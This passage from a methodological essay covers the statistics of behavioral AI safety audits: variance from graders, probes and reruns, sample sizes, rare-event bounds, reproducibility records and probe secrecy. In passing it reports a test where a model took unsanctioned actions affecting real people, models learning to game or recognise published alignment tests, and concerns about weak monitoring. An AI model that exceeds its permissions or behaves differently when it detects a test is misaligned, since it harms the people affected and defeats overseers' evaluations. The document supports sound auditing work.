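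Chance variation can also look like an interaction when each combination has only one run. This is unlikely to explain much of the result in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, where each combination has about 650 answers on average. The leaderboards rarely repeat a combination, so Hardy and colleagues' residual combines the highest-order interaction with run-to-run variation and unstable grading. Separating these would require repeated runs and, ideally, repeated grading.

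The effect of a grading prompt also depends on the grader model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) estimated an η² of 0.012 for prompting strategy and 0.056 for its interaction with the grader model. An evaluator who tests a new grading prompt on one grader model could therefore be wrong about its effect on another.

### No study crosses all five sources

No known study varies the random seed, conversation path, probe wording, grader and model version in one crossed design. The closest ones leave out at least two:

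| Study | Repeated runs | Probe wording | Grader | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When No Benchmark Exists* | Ten per combination | Fixed | Several sizes, crossed | Fixed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Fixed | Five models, crossed | Fixed |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Five per scenario | Fixed | Repeated grading by the same model | Fixed |
| Slater and colleagues | About 20 per condition | Changed along with the auditor's material or brief | Three models, averaged | Fixed |
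| Facchini | Repeated single prompts | Fixed | None needed | Repeated over time |

All of these studies also leave the random seed and the conversation path combined in the variation between runs.

A more complete experiment would not be prohibitively large. Four products in two versions each, ten scenarios in two wordings, two auditors and five runs per combination would require 1,600 conversations. If three graders scored every conversation, they would produce 4,800 scores. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the path, the experimenters would also need to branch some conversations from saved points.

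## How many runs an audit needs

The number of runs an audit needs depends on whether the auditor wants to rank two targets or to show that one target meets a pass mark, has changed since the last version, or almost never misbehaves. The table shows how many runs each claim requires in the invented audit, where scores range from 1 to 10 and lower is better.

| Claim | As scored by one named grader | As any competent grader would score it |
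|---|---|---|
| One target scores lower than another (true gap 0.5 points) | 88 conversations per target | 196 per target, five graders |
| A target is below a pass mark of 4 (true score 3.5) | 45 | 100, ten graders |
| A target's score on a fixed set of probes has changed (true change 0.5 points) | 69 per version | 145 per version, five graders |
| A behavior occurs in fewer than 1% of conversations | 300 without a single case | More than 300, because graders miss cases |

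Each conversation uses a different probe, and every grader scores every conversation. The first three rows give an 80% chance of confirming the claim if it is true, at the usual 5% significance level. The calculations for these rows assume that the invented variances are known, but a real auditor would have to estimate them.

### More reruns, more probes or more graders

Ten probes with one run each and one grader gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.72 and a dependability index of 0.54. An auditor with a larger budget could extend that design in several ways:

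| Probes × runs × graders | Conversations per target | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability index | Standard error of a difference | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1 × 1 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 × 10 × 1 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 100 × 1 × 1 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 50 × 1 × 2 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The last three designs all need 100 gradings per target. Using 100 different probes is more precise than running ten probes ten times each, because reruns leave the target–probe variance at 0.30/10, while new probes reduce it to 0.30/100. Both designs reduce the run variance to 0.80/100. For a given number of conversations, new probes are therefore always at least as precise as reruns.

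Reruns make sense when good probes are expensive to write. The most economical number of runs per probe, for ranking targets, is:

n_r = √[(cost of a probe / cost of a conversation) × (σ²(r) + σ²(e)) / σ²(mp)]

This formula assumes one grader. With the invented variances, it gives about two runs if a probe costs the same as a conversation and about four if a probe costs four times as much.

The design with two graders is the most precise in the table, even though it has half as many conversations. Grading also uses relatively few tokens. *When No Benchmark Exists* reports that in the SimpleAudit experiments, the grader used about 18% of the tokens, the auditor 34% and the target 48%. At those proportions, 100 conversations with one grader use about as many tokens as 58 conversations with five graders. The relative error would be 0.064 with one grader and 0.030 with five. Token prices differ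 between models, so the best split of a fixed budget may be different.

Kishore found a similar pattern when projecting the reliability of AI graders from simulated data. One grading model with one wording of the instructions gave a reliability coefficient of 0.74. Repeating each grading five times raised it only to 0.78, while four gradings from two models with two wordings gave 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so the exact figures do not carry over to audits. The repeated gradings were consistent (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93), so an auditor who checked only repeatability would have thought one model with one wording was good enough.

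### Ranking two targets

When two targets face the same probes and graders, only the effects in the relative error remain in the difference between their scores. These effects occur once for each target, and if they are independent, their variances add:

variance of the difference = relative error + relative error

standard error of the difference = √(2 × relative error)

For 100 probes with one run and one grader, the standard error of the difference between two targets is √(2 × 0.064), or 0.36 points. If each target had its own grader, the graders' general harshness would no longer cancel. That would add 2 × 0.20 to the variance and roughly double the standard error to 0.73 points.

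A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real gap. Power is 80% when the gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84. Detecting a gap of 0.5 points with 80% power therefore requires a standard error of 0.5/2.8, or 0.18, and a relative error of about 0.016.

If the claim is about graders in general, an audit with a single grader cannot meet that requirement, because the target–grader variance contributes 0.05 however many probes the auditor adds. The standard error therefore cannot fall below √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, a level that two graders reach with 50 probes. With five graders the contribution falls to 0.01, and 196 probes bring the total variance down to 0.016. If the claim concerns only one named grader, the target–grader effect is part of what the audit measures, and 88 probes are enough.

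Ranking several targets takes more probes than comparing two. Six targets form 15 pairs, and keeping the overall risk of finding a false difference at 5% requires a stricter test for each pair. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, raises the number of probes needed from 88 to 160.

Confirming a small gap between models can take many runs. Given the rerun noise that Pulipaka and colleagues measured, it would take about 40 complete runs of each model to confirm the 1.2-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6-Astra on the same 390 sycophancy scenarios.

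### When more data makes an interval worse

A confidence interval based only on the spread of one grader's scores across probes leaves out the error from the choice of grader. Adding probes narrows the interval but does not reduce that error.

In the invented audit, the spread across probes suggests an error variance of 1.8/n for one target's score, where n is the number of probes. The actual variance for a claim about any competent grader is 1.8/n + 0.25. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value:

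| Probes, one run each, one grader | Interval for one score | Interval for a difference between targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 39% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 25% |

Messing found the same decline in simulations based on variances from real grading data. Intervals that left out variance from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions covered the true value less often as the number of items grew. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, they covered it 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included both.

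Messing also used the variances from the AILuminate safety benchmark to project the precision of 360 possible designs. Moving from one grader and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The cut would have been 67% if all of the variance had shrunk in proportion to the number of gradings. A design with five wordings, three graders and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original and lowered the standard error by only a few percent more. Having more graders score fewer items lowered the standard error by 9% at the original cost.

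The three wordings were versions of the grader's instructions, so the 49% does not show how much an audit would gain from rewording its scenarios.

Because MMLU has known correct answers, Messing could use it to compare the accuracy of different ways of spending the same budget. Asking each question three times in the same wording wasted most of the budget. Using new questions first, and adding wordings only after the pool of 200 questions ran out, roughly halved the error compared with standard single-wording testing.

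### Passing a threshold

Whether a target meets a pass mark depends on its absolute score, so differences in probe difficulty and grader harshness no longer cancel. With 100 probes and one grader, the standard error of one score is 0.52. To claim with 95% confidence that a target is below 4, an auditor needs an observed score at least 1.645 standard errors lower, which means 3.15 or less. With 50 probes and two graders, a score of 3.35 is low enough. Even with unlimited probes, a single grader would require a score of 3.18 or less.

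A target whose true score is 3.5 would therefore usually fail to qualify under any of these designs. Giving it an 80% chance of qualifying requires a standard error of 0.5/(1.645 + 0.842), or 0.20, which ten graders and 100 probes achieve. If the pass mark is defined by one named grader's scores, 45 probes are enough, because that grader's harshness is part of the standard. Naming the grader in the rule can save a great deal of work, but the pass mark then applies only to that grader's scores.

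The choice of probes matters as well as their number. For pass/fail results, Stanford AIMS Lab describes how precision varies with the level being measured. Each probe contributes P(1 − P) to the *test information*, where P is the probability that the target fails it. If the difficulty of the probes is known, the standard error of the target's level on the log-odds scale is:

standard error = 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over all probes)

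If a target fails 100 probes half the time, the standard error of its estimated log-odds of failure is 1/√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.20. If it fails them 2% of the time, the standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.71. An audit can therefore separate poor targets well while providing little information about good ones. For a pass/fail decision, the most useful probes are those that a target at the pass mark would fail about half the time.

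A pass also means less if the developer can try several times. The best of ten equally precise, independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors better than the true value. Suppose a target's true score is 4.5 and its developer audits it ten times, with new probes and a new grader each time. If each audit has a standard error of 0.52, the best result would average 4.5 − 1.54 × 0.52, or 3.7, which is low enough to pass. In a simulation with the ideology data, Messing found that reporting the best of ten variants raised the score by 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over five wordings and three graders reduced that gain by 46%.

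### Detecting a change

An auditor who compares two versions of a model on the same probes can leave the target–probe variance out of the error if the claim is only about those probes. With one named grader, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 1.10/N), where N is the number of conversations per version. Detecting a change of 0.5 points then takes 69 conversations per version.

That figure assumes that conversations in the same session share no error. If session effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as in the earlier example, running one session per version leaves a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.04), or 0.28. This exceeds the required 0.18 however many conversations the session contains. Running five sessions per version, with 28 conversations each, would be enough.

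For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating power before deciding how many runs to make. They warn that improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points, which papers often report from a single run, may be noise. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a difference with m complete runs of each agent is 1.5 × √(2/m), so 80% power takes the following number of runs:

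| True improvement | Complete runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. These figures apply to the same 500 tasks, and an improvement on those tasks might not extend to new ones.

### Do ten reruns settle a score?

*When No Benchmark Exists* reports that SimpleAudit scores settle to within about one point on a 0-to-100 scale by ten reruns. The researchers took ten runs, repeatedly picked subsets of one to nine, and measured how far each subset's average was from the average of all ten. For safe targets, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine.

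A fall of this size would occur with any ten numbers. If a subset contains nine different runs, it leaves out one run, with score x. Let x̄ be the average of all ten. The average of the nine then differs from x̄ by:

(10x̄ − x)/9 − x̄ = (x̄ − x)/9

This is one-ninth of the omitted run's distance from x̄. The typical gap with nine runs is therefore one-ninth of the gap with one run, or 8.3/9 = 0.92. With all ten runs the gap would be zero, because the subset would be the reference. The test measures how close a subset's mean is to the ten-run mean, but an auditor needs to know how close the ten-run mean is to the target's long-run average.

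The paper calls the procedure a bootstrap, which usually means that the same run can appear more than once in a subset. Sampling with repeats would shrink the gap only about threefold, to 2.8 points, so the published figures suggest that the subsets had no repeats. The paper's Petri analysis shows the same pattern for the "concerning" score, which falls from 0.38 to 0.04 for safe targets and from 0.62 to 0.07 for abliterated ones. Petri's score for input hallucination falls only about fourfold, from 1.47 to 0.38, which doesn't fit sampling with or without repeats. The released analysis code should show why.

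The gap between one run and the mean of ten still gives a usable estimate of the noise. If scores are roughly normal, this gap averages 0.757 standard deviations, so a gap of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. A ten-run average then has a standard error of 11/√10, or about 3.5 points, and a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. Reducing the average error to one point would take about 77 runs.

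These figures seem to be for the whole eight-scenario pack, although the paper's appendix describes them as per-scenario. If 11 points were the standard deviation for a single scenario, averaging eight independent scenarios would reduce it to about 4, but a separate experiment with a different grader found run-to-run standard deviations of 8 to 12 points for the Norwegian safety pack. The larger models' standard deviations on the full set of 36 Norwegian scenarios also fit the pack interpretation, since they were about 5 points, which corresponds to 5 × √(36/8), or about 11, for eight scenarios.

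Ten reruns are still enough for some of the paper's comparisons. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis led Gemma by 6.0 points across all 36 scenarios, and the reported standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 1 to 11. Its lead was 5.0 points on the safety scenarios alone, but scaling the standard deviations to those eight scenarios gives an interval of roughly −5 to 15, so the data do not show which model is safer on them. Both intervals treat the scenarios as fixed and would be wider for a claim about Norwegian safety questions in general.

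### Bounding a rare behavior

Suppose an auditor runs n independent conversations and none of them shows a certain behavior. If the probability of the behavior in each conversation is P, the chance of this clean result is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so the bound is about 3/n. A hundred clean conversations rule out rates above about 3%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. One case raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

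The usual normal approximation fails when no cases are observed, because its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is then zero. Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. After ten clean runs, an auditor using this approximation would report a rate of 0% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against intervals based on it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

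The 3/n bound applies only to cases the grader would detect. If the grader catches a share s of real cases, the bound on the true rate is 3/(s × n). SimpleAudit's best and worst local graders miss about 10% and 44% of real cases, which would give bounds of 3.3/n and 5.4/n. The rate also refers to audit conversations, in which the auditor is trying to provoke the behavior, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see it.

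### Clustered runs carry less information

Conversations that share a scenario, or that test for the same failure, tend to have similar scores. If an audit has clusters of m conversations and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent conversations by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the invented audit with ten probes and ten runs each, two runs of one target on the same probe share the probe and target–probe effects, so their correlation is (0.40 + 0.30)/1.80, or 0.39. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.39 = 4.5, so the 100 conversations estimate the target's score across all probes about as precisely as 22 independent ones would.

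In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several edited versions of a chat dataset to see whether removing suspicious examples would prevent misalignment. They ran 1,500 Petri audits on each resulting model, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 failure modes, and compared its "concerning" scores with those of the original model on the same scenarios.

The initial intervals were computed as if the 1,500 comparisons were independent. Resampling whole failure modes instead made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and none of the fine-tuned models then differed clearly from the original. With the study's own method, the score increased by 0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.40.

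Squaring 2.6 and 3.3 gives design effects of about 7 and 11, so the 1,500 audits had the precision of roughly 140 to 220 independent ones. With 100 scenarios per failure mode, a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.10 between scenarios in the same mode is enough to produce design effects this large. Because there are only fifteen clusters, the widths of the new intervals are uncertain by about 20%.

Comparisons between the fine-tuned models were more precise, because effects common to a failure mode partly cancel. The model trained on the filtered data scored 0.12 lower than one trained on a random half of the data, with a cluster-based interval of 0.01 to 0.25. However, Chen and colleagues trained only one model per editing method, so this interval leaves out variation between training runs, which more audits of the same models could not reveal.

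Clustering weakens the rare-event bound in the same way. If 1,500 clean audits had a design effect between 7 and 11, the bound would rise from 0.2% to somewhere between about 1.4% and 2.2%. These figures are rough because a rare behavior may cluster more or less strongly than an average score, and there is no way to tell which from audits that found no cases.

The worst case is a behavior that some probes always trigger and others never trigger. Ten probes with 100 clean runs each would then provide only ten independent observations. The auditor could say that these ten probes do not trigger the behavior, but up to 26% of similar probes still might. A thousand different probes with one clean run each would lower that figure to 0.3%.

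### Three graders say little about graders in general

All of these plans need estimates of the variance components, and the grader variance is usually the hardest to estimate. If an audit has k graders whose harshness is normally distributed, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is at least √(2/(k − 1)):

| Graders | Relative standard error of the grader variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
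| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 51 | 20% |

More transcripts do not help, because they only measure the harshness of the same few graders more exactly.

In the invented audit, the true grader variance is 0.20. Even if the study measured each grader's harshness perfectly, 95% of estimates from three graders would fall between 0.005 and 0.74. Across that range, the projected dependability index for the design with 50 probes and two graders would vary from 0.89 to 0.54, while the true figure is 0.76. An auditor whose estimate fell near the low end of the variance range would conclude that one grader is enough.

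With ten graders, the estimates would range from 0.06 to 0.42. An auditor who cannot find that many suitable models can limit the claim to the graders used and report each grader's scores separately. Messing found that 95% intervals based on only a few graders or wordings typically covered the true value 80% to 90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the estimated variances and reanalyzes them, raised the coverage to about 95%.

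### A pilot and then the main study

For grading tasks, Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions, or about 450 gradings, with a second grader on some of the items. In simulations, this kind of analysis identified the most useful single improvement 98% of the time. An audit conversation costs far more than a grading, so an audit pilot has to use fewer of them. The following procedure adapts Messing's pilot to the invented audit.

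1. **State the claim and the smallest difference that matters.** For example, the auditor may want to detect a gap of 0.5 points between two targets, as scored by one named grader. This fixes the standard error at 0.18.

2. **Run a crossed pilot.** Four targets, 30 probes, two runs of each pair and three graders make 240 conversations and 720 gradings.

3. **Estimate the variance components with their uncertainty.** This pilot would estimate the target–probe variance with a relative error of about 43%, but the sum of the target–probe and run variances with only about 12%. If the main study will run each probe once, only the sum matters. An auditor who wants to know whether reruns are worthwhile needs a larger pilot.

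4. **Compare designs using cautious values.** If the estimated sum is 1.1, the auditor might plan for 1.3. The number of probes then rises from 88 to 101. For the grader variance, the whole plausible range needs checking, because a pilot with three graders barely constrains it.

5. **Fix the number of conversations before looking at the main results.** An auditor who tests for a difference after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. The pilot may guide the number of probes, but dropping probes because they failed to separate the targets would exaggerate the difference.

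6. **Recalculate the error from the main study.** The analysis should resample whole probes, or whole failure modes if the probes fall into such groups. If the variance turns out larger than planned, the auditor should report the wider interval and the smallest difference the study could have detected.

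## Designing an external audit that others can reproduce

Others can check a published audit score in three ways. *Regrading* means scoring the stored transcripts again, with the same grader or another one. *Rerunning* means holding new conversations with the same scenarios, wordings, auditor, grader and settings. A *fresh repeat* keeps the target and the trait but uses new scenarios or wordings, another auditor and another grader. Recalculating the published averages from the stored scores is also worth doing, but it only checks the arithmetic.

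Each check redraws different terms of the earlier model, so each should land at a different distance from the original result. The figures below use the invented variances and an audit with 100 probes, one run each and one grader. If nothing has gone wrong, 95% of checks will come within this many points of the original:

| Check | Effects that change | One target's score | Difference between two targets |
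|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade, same grader | Part of e | At most 0.15 | At most 0.2 |
| Regrade, another grader | g, mg, e | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Rerun | r, e | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fresh repeat | p, mp, g, mg, r, e | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If a rerun differs from the original score by 0.5 points, the second auditor should suspect that the target, the auditor or a setting has changed. The same difference would not be unusual after a fresh repeat. The last row understates the normal spread because the invented model has only one auditor and therefore no variance between auditors.

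A fresh repeat changes several things at once, so the cause of a large gap in scores is unclear. To find it, the second auditor can swap one component at a time, as *When No Benchmark Exists* also suggests. Regrading the stored transcripts is the cheapest first step because it requires no new conversations. If another grader moves the score by a full point, the grader explains much of the gap.

A result that holds up in a rerun can still be less certain than it looks. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in which 17 models ran under six agent programs. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variance between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models they don't overlap. When Messing added the variance between tasks and between agent programs, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

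Some tests are too dangerous to rerun. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. An exact rerun could cause the same harm again, and AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests, so the stored transcripts are the main evidence. Anthropic and AISI have each published an analysis of the incident. Repeated runs also mattered in the original test, because a single run would have missed the behavior about 79% of the time.

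### What to fix, record and publish

Regrading requires the transcripts, the rubric and the grader's instructions. Rerunning requires every setting, and a fresh repeat also requires the rule by which the first auditor chose the scenarios. The following record supports all three:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact identifier, provider, and date and time of each session; for open weights, the file version and numerical precision |
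| System prompts | Full text for target, auditor and grader, including any text the auditor wrote for the target |
| Scenarios | Version of the set, every wording used and the selection rule |
| Auditor | Identifier, instructions, tools and any background material |
| Grader | Identifier, rubric, instructions and the rule for combining several graders |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings, token limits, and whether reasoning was on |
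| Conversation | Turn limit, and whether the auditor could roll back or write part of a reply |
| Exclusions | Every failed, blocked or discarded run, with the reason |
| Transcripts | Complete text, including discarded branches, with each score and the grader's reasons |
| Analysis | A plan dated before the main runs, the code, and any departure from the plan |

The auditor should fix most of these before the first scored conversation. The auditor can record dates and exclusions only as the audit proceeds, but can write the exclusion rules beforehand.

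Recording only "default settings" is inadequate because a provider can change its defaults. SimpleAudit lists a temperature of 0.7 for its local models, along with limits on which candidate words a model may draw and a repetition penalty. It used GPT-5's default parameters, so a later rerun of that part might use different values. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic also used each target's default sampling settings, and it turned off reasoning for its own and OpenAI's models in the hope of seeing more varied behavior. Repeating that audit with reasoning on would test a different configuration.

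Hardware is harder to hold constant. SimpleAudit did not keep it fixed but archived every output, so others can regenerate the published figures without running a model. It also gives the exact code version for each tool.

Excluding conversations can change a result, and the average alone won't show it. Suppose an auditor starts 100 conversations, 20 break down, and the target misbehaves in 12 of the rest. The misbehavior rate is 15% of completed conversations or 12% of all conversations started. Berriche and colleagues found a much larger effect in cybersecurity benchmarks, where the choice of denominator changed one score by 99.8 percentage points. They also reconstructed each benchmark twice, once from its documentation and once from its released code, and recorded where the two disagreed. A second auditor should do the same with the original audit before attributing a failed rerun to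 the target.

The dated plan protects against choosing settings that happen to favor one conclusion. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research that used language models to label text. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by picking the model and prompt.

### A Norwegian procurement comparison

SimpleAudit comes with a *claim contract*, a list of the claims its scores can support and the conditions that must stay fixed for each. The researchers tried it on a decision that a Norwegian public agency might face, between two families of models that the agency could run on its own computers. They tested Borealis and Gemma 3 at four sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios, with five turns per conversation and ten runs. Qwen3.5-122B was both auditor and grader. Higher scores are safer, and a *critical failure* is the most severe grade. The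 table applies the contract to the largest models, with 27 billion parameters:

| Claim the contract covers | Result | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| One target scores higher than another | Borealis 43.7, Gemma 37.6 | That Borealis is safe in general |
| The difference lies in particular categories | Borealis ahead by 8.2 points in healthcare, 8.2 in public services, 5.0 in safety and 1.6 in language | That the categories cover every risk |
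| Rates of critical failure differ | Borealis 15.3%, Gemma 22.8% | That either model complies with the law or is fit to deploy |
| The comparison depends on the grader | One grader only, so no result | Which grader is right |

The empty result in the last row is a weakness by the researchers' own standard. They say any audit should disclose, at a minimum, evidence of how sensitive the comparison is to the grader, along with the instrument, the models in each role, confidence intervals, the measure of risk and the claims that the audit does not support.

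Another experiment in the same paper shows why both scores must come from one instrument. The researchers also ran Gemma on the four Norwegian scenario sets with a smaller Qwen grader, and Gemma scored roughly 3 to 6 points higher at the three sizes tested. The largest Gemma averaged 44. An agency that compared this with Borealis's 43.7 from the main experiment would conclude that the models were equally safe, although Borealis led by 6 points under the same set-up.

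Publishing several measures also prevents a misleading summary. In the language category, the largest Borealis model had a slightly better average than Gemma but a critical-failure rate 3.8 percentage points higher. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios, so the difference is 3 of 80 conversations. Three conversations are too few to count against Borealis, but they are enough reason for someone at the agency to read the transcripts.

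The audit can also help the agency decide how large a model to buy. Borealis scored 4.6 with 1 billion parameters, 27.9 with 4 billion, 42.3 with 12 billion and 43.7 with 27 billion. Going from 12 to 27 billion added 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 6 that accounts only for variation between reruns, so the audit gives the agency no good reason to pay for the largest model. Even that model passed only 21.7% of its conversations. The researchers call the exercise a sensitivity analysis rather than a recommendation, and want local experts to judge whether the scenarios represent the agency's work.

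### Official guidance

The main official text on the statistics of AI evaluation is AI 800-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026. It distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the specific questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. In generalizability theory, the questions are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy.

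In *New Report*, its announcement of the publication, NIST writes that common ways of analyzing benchmarks may "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty". The usual standard error, calculated across questions, suits generalized accuracy (accuracy on all questions of that kind) but is too large for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the questions asked). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. For generalized accuracy, "precision can be increased by running more trials per item". The announcement gives no minimum number and explains that no single formula suits every evaluation. NIST wants evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

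In one example from NIST's guidance, a group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently across trials than they did each fallacy question, but their performance varied more between table questions. If the same questions were run again, the table score would be more repeatable, even though the two averages match. NIST's examples are all benchmarks with correct answers, so anyone who applies the guidance to an external audit still has to add the auditor and grader as sources of error.

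NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices in three stages: defining objectives, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories publicly commit to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators to assess the most capable models. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Neither condition ensures that others can reproduce a result, because an independent evaluator can still publish too little for anyone to check.

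### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, on several reviews of its risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's argument that misaligned behavior by its models posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

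This review critically examined someone else's evidence, so it offers no experiment to rerun. A reader can compare its reasoning with the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which gives four arguments that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One of them is Anthropic's own alignment assessment, which outsiders can't regrade or rerun without the in-house scenarios and transcripts. The review also drew on private material, including examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

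METR then received much wider access, which Anthropic calls "employee-like". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers could therefore check less of the evaluators' evidence than in October, even though the evaluators knew more.

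Anthropic says it keeps such information secret because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Ajeya Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders cannot examine. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardized claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Both positions have merit for a risk assessment that draws on training methods and computing budgets. The case for secrecy is weaker for a behavioral audit of a released model, because the transcripts record conversations that a customer could have had, and the auditor can withhold the few with hazardous content.

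When evidence must stay private, an evaluator can at least mark which conclusions depend on it. METR (2026) listed public and nonpublic evidence separately in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Open weights remove much of this difficulty. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested a later model in the Chinese Kimi series for misalignment, honesty, resistance to jailbreaks and other traits, and published the logs. He compared two configurations:

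| | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The developer | A third party, using the official weights |
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Provider's filter | Active | None |

He also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as controls, under the same protocol and in the same period. However, two of these models are proprietary, and their developers could alter or withdraw them.

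Auditors can rerun the first configuration only while the developer still serves the same model behind the same filter. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the second for as long as copies of the weights exist. Because the two differ in host, reasoning and filter, a gap between their scores can't be attributed to any one of these. Running the official weights with reasoning on and no filter would show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

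Two audits of the same model do not necessarily check each other's results. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, also tested Kimi K3, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures hacking ability, so it can't confirm or contradict Agarwal's results on honesty.

### Publishing probes without giving them away

Once an auditor publishes the scenarios, a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting them with other text from the internet. Petri's scenario library is public, and Anthropic invites others to add to it. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests. Keeping scenarios secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents anyone else from rerunning the audit.

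An auditor can publish a description of the population of probes and draw a new secret sample for each audit. The description would cover the behavior, the range of situations, the pressure that the auditor may apply, and the procedure for writing and rejecting scenarios, with some worked examples. Before the audit, the auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the sample, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Releasing the sample afterward lets others rerun the audit and confirm that the auditor used those probes.

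With 100 probes, drawing new ones for a rerun makes the two audits only slightly harder to compare. In the invented example, a rerun with the same probes should come within 0.29 points of the original score. A rerun with new probes but the same auditor and grader should come within 0.37 points.

Fresh probes can also reveal training on the old ones. Suppose a new target and an older one, released before the probes became public, both face 100 published and 100 fresh probes. If the new target has learned the published set, its advantage over the older one will be larger there than on the fresh set:

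estimated effect of exposure = (old − new) on published probes − (old − new) on fresh probes

Lower scores are better here, so a positive result suggests training on the published set. Differences in difficulty between the two sets cancel if they affect both targets equally. Any constant grader bias toward one target also cancels. With the invented variances, the standard error is √(4 × 1.40/100), or 0.24 points. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 points.

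However, a developer can use the same description to write its own probes and train on those. This may improve the target's behavior everywhere, but if the target has only learned what an audit looks like, fresh probes from the same population will show the same false improvement. Either a scenario's premise, such as giving the model unusual authority, or clumsy details, such as an implausible user, may reveal the test. Anthropic tried to remove the clumsy details from Petri by rewriting scenarios and filtering the auditor's messages. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%, so many remained.

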